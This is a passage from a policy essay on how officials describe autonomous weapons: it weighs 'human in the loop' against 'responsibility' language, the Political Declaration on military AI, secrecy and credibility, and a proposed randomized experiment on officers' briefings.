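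Allen proposed a public handbook in his 2022 CSIS paper, with a diagram of which weapons need review and an explanation of which features make a weapon autonomous. The Pentagon later put a diagram in the directive, but no public handbook seems to have followed. A handbook could explain cases that a chart cannot, such as the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. But an officer who never opened the 15-page directive may not open a handbook either. The White House now wants the directive reviewed every year, so old copies of a handbook could also mislead people.

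### Should officials stop talking about the loop?

Horowitz wants the Pentagon to direct officials across the services to talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of a "human in the loop." He argues that "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight in combat, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. Somebody is always responsible for using force, so officials can accurately describe any weapon's use this way.

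That is also the weakness of his proposal. The statement is true of both a sailor who switches the Phalanx to automatic mode and a pilot who fires at one particular aircraft, so a listener can't tell from it whether a person or the software picks the target.

The word "responsibility" can also overstate a person's part in an attack. Whoever launches Horowitz's hypothetical air combat missile may well be responsible for the result without having chosen the aircraft it hits.

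Still, a commander who expects to answer for every attack has a strong reason to find out what the software will do. The newest American policy, a June memorandum, already says that commanders at every level "remain personally accountable", according to Small Wars Journal. That month, a Defense Department official told NOTUS in consecutive sentences that a human operator had always been in the loop and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. The language of responsibility had therefore not replaced the older language of a human in the loop.

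The directive never contained the phrase "in the loop", so editing the directive can't stop officials from using it. The phrase can be useful when the speaker specifies which decision it covers, and Horowitz accepts that it arguably makes sense in nuclear weapons policy. For other weapons, he is right that the phrase alone misleads, but his replacement needs a second sentence on who chooses the target and how late someone can stop the attack.

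### Name the function

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case against another popular word. Military "AI" can mean software that sifts intelligence, recommends targets, guides a drone over the last mile after it loses contact with its operator, controls a weapon throughout an engagement or coordinates a swarm. It can also mean software for logistics and office work. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another, so people should name the system and its use. For example, automation bias is a serious concern when an officer reads a list of recommended targets, but a drone attacking without a link has no operator reading its output.

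Naming a product may not be specific enough to show where a limit lies. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image recognition, text analysis and a tool that answers questions in plain English. Allen similarly asks whether the whole F-35 fighter programme, which costs more than $8.5 billion a year, would be building "AI-enabled" weapons if one of the aircraft's many sensors used machine learning. The Pentagon had not defined the term when he wrote, and the 2023 directive's glossary doesn't define it either.

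Wood and colleagues focus on systems and mostly set aside how people use them, though they acknowledge that context usually matters more to whether a use is permissible. A commander has to consider how a system is used, because the same Patriot battery needs authorisation to fire in one mode but not in another. A useful description would therefore give the function, the mode and the conditions, such as "In automatic mode, the drone chooses which radar in Area K to attack."

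CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would instead broaden the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system to cover a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. This might bring software like Maven under stricter rules. But "autonomous" would then apply to even more arrangements, and officials would have to specify which step the software controlled.

States at the United Nations disagree even about what the names of a weapon's functions mean. India, Japan and Singapore want to define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets, while New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain think selecting already includes identifying. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes such disputes to states' interests in how many weapons any new rules would cover. A brigade can avoid this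 dispute by writing its orders in whole sentences instead of relying on these terms.

### What other countries hear

Allied forces mostly need to know where and when the weapon may attack, and how it recognises friends. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado lacked identification codes, which an agreed definition of autonomy would not have supplied. Giving allies the times and boundaries of an attack area is also safer than assuring them that no autonomous weapons will operate in a valley, because American and British officers could understand that assurance differently, while times and boundaries are much harder to misread.

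Adversaries could misread public statements, as Allen's hypersonic example shows. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. When Mike White, of the Pentagon's hypersonics office, said he wanted future ones to use autonomy, he seems to have meant only guidance and navigation. But a foreign officer who heard this might think the missiles would choose their own targets in flight. If such a missile could carry a nuclear warhead, the officer might fear that a launch against one base could turn into an attack on another, and would have only minutes to decide how to respond.

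White could have reduced the risk by saying that software would adjust the flight path and that people would choose the target before launch, if that was the plan. Americans can make the opposite mistake about Russia. According to Allen, Russian manufacturers routinely describe automated weapons as using AI even when the weapons contain no machine learning.

Foreign media can also drop the qualifications from a carefully worded policy. In June 2026 Russian media picked up a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's revised doctrine for choosing targets. Sputnik's Chinese-language *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reported that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The headline of Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) presented this possibility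 as a plan, stating that the Pentagon "will entrust" AI with choosing targets in future wars. The Russian public may have no better source than such headlines, though Russian officers presumably do.

### The Political Declaration

The main American attempt to set shared expectations is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgments that suit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The people who approve its use include commanders, whom the American directive doesn't require anyone to certify. But the declaration has no syllabus or test, and each state decides what information about its own implementation is "appropriate" to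 release.

The declaration describes autonomy as a spectrum in which a system operates without further human intervention after activation. That description doesn't mention targets, so a hypersonic missile that only steers itself could count as autonomous under the declaration but not under Directive 3000.09. American officials could therefore use "autonomous" correctly under either document and still mislead a foreign listener.

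By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). The number had reached 54 when the endorsing states first met in March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). A few more may have joined since, but American interest seems to have faded. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States was stepping back from leadership on these issues, and referred to training and similar help "previously done" under the declaration.

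By late February, 40 states had endorsed the text of the 2026 summit on military AI, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's text, according to RSIS (2026). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that the United States and China both declined to sign. These summits are separate from the Political Declaration, so this doesn't mean that any state has withdrawn from it.

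### Why be vague, and why doubt a clear statement?

A government may have good reasons not to publish its limits. If an enemy learned that the repaired radar drone pulls up whenever a radar stops transmitting, radar crews would switch off their radars as it approached. A government might offer reassurance by saying that an operator must approve every attack, but the enemy would then know that jamming could stop the drone. Vague wording also helps governments sign the same text and keep their options open.

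Secrecy can go further than these reasons justify, as with the Pentagon's silence about senior reviews. Naming a weapon could reveal that it exists, but it is hard to see how an enemy could exploit the total number of reviews. Publishing that number would let outsiders see whether anyone uses the process.

An adversary may not believe even a clear statement of the limit. The limit is set in software or orders, which outsiders can't see, and a drone that asks for approval one day may be able to attack without it the next. Governments also have a reason to claim more restraint than they practise. Letting a rival inspect the code might prove the claim for one version, but the next update could change the limit, and the inspection would also help the rival fool the drone. A cautious rival will probably plan for what the weapon can do, whatever its owner has promised.

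Clear statements are still useful to people who have reason to believe them, such as the country's own troops and allies. They also give journalists and legislators something specific to check after an attack.

### A test of the remedies

No published study seems to have tested whether any wording, display or course helps commanders predict when a weapon will attack by itself. The West Point experiment comes closest to testing wording, because it varied how the adviser was described, but the cadets did not have to predict what a weapon would do. The US Army's questionnaires before and after training measured trust rather than the ability to predict a weapon's behaviour. The mistaken statement to NOTUS does not prove that the 2023 rewrite failed, because nobody had counted such mistakes before the rewrite.

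A fairly small experiment could compare loop language with responsibility language. Researchers would randomly give officers one of four briefings about the radar drone, then a prediction test that includes a lost link:

| | Phrase alone | Phrase plus functions |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | "A human is in the loop." | The same, plus "The drone chooses which radar to attack. If the link fails, it may still attack, and nobody can stop it." |
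| Responsibility | "A human is responsible for every attack." | The same, plus the same description |

The functional description would presumably help officers answer the question about the lost link, since it contains the answer. It would be more interesting to see whether officers who read it still make more mistakes when the briefing also mentions a loop. If they do, Horowitz has a strong case for dropping the phrase; otherwise, officials could keep it as long as they added the description.

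With 60 officers per briefing, researchers could compare 120 who read the description with 120 who didn't. If the description cut the share who wrongly expected the drone to ask first from 30 to 15 percent, the researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They would need more officers to test whether the loop phrase does harm only when the description is missing.

In a simulator, researchers could again randomly show the same officers either "link lost" or the longer warning, then ask whether a platoon could safely approach the radar. To test a course, they could randomly choose which units take it first and test all the units before the rest begin. They should repeat the test three months later and again after a software update, when officers may remember the briefing well but the drone no longer behaves as the briefing described.
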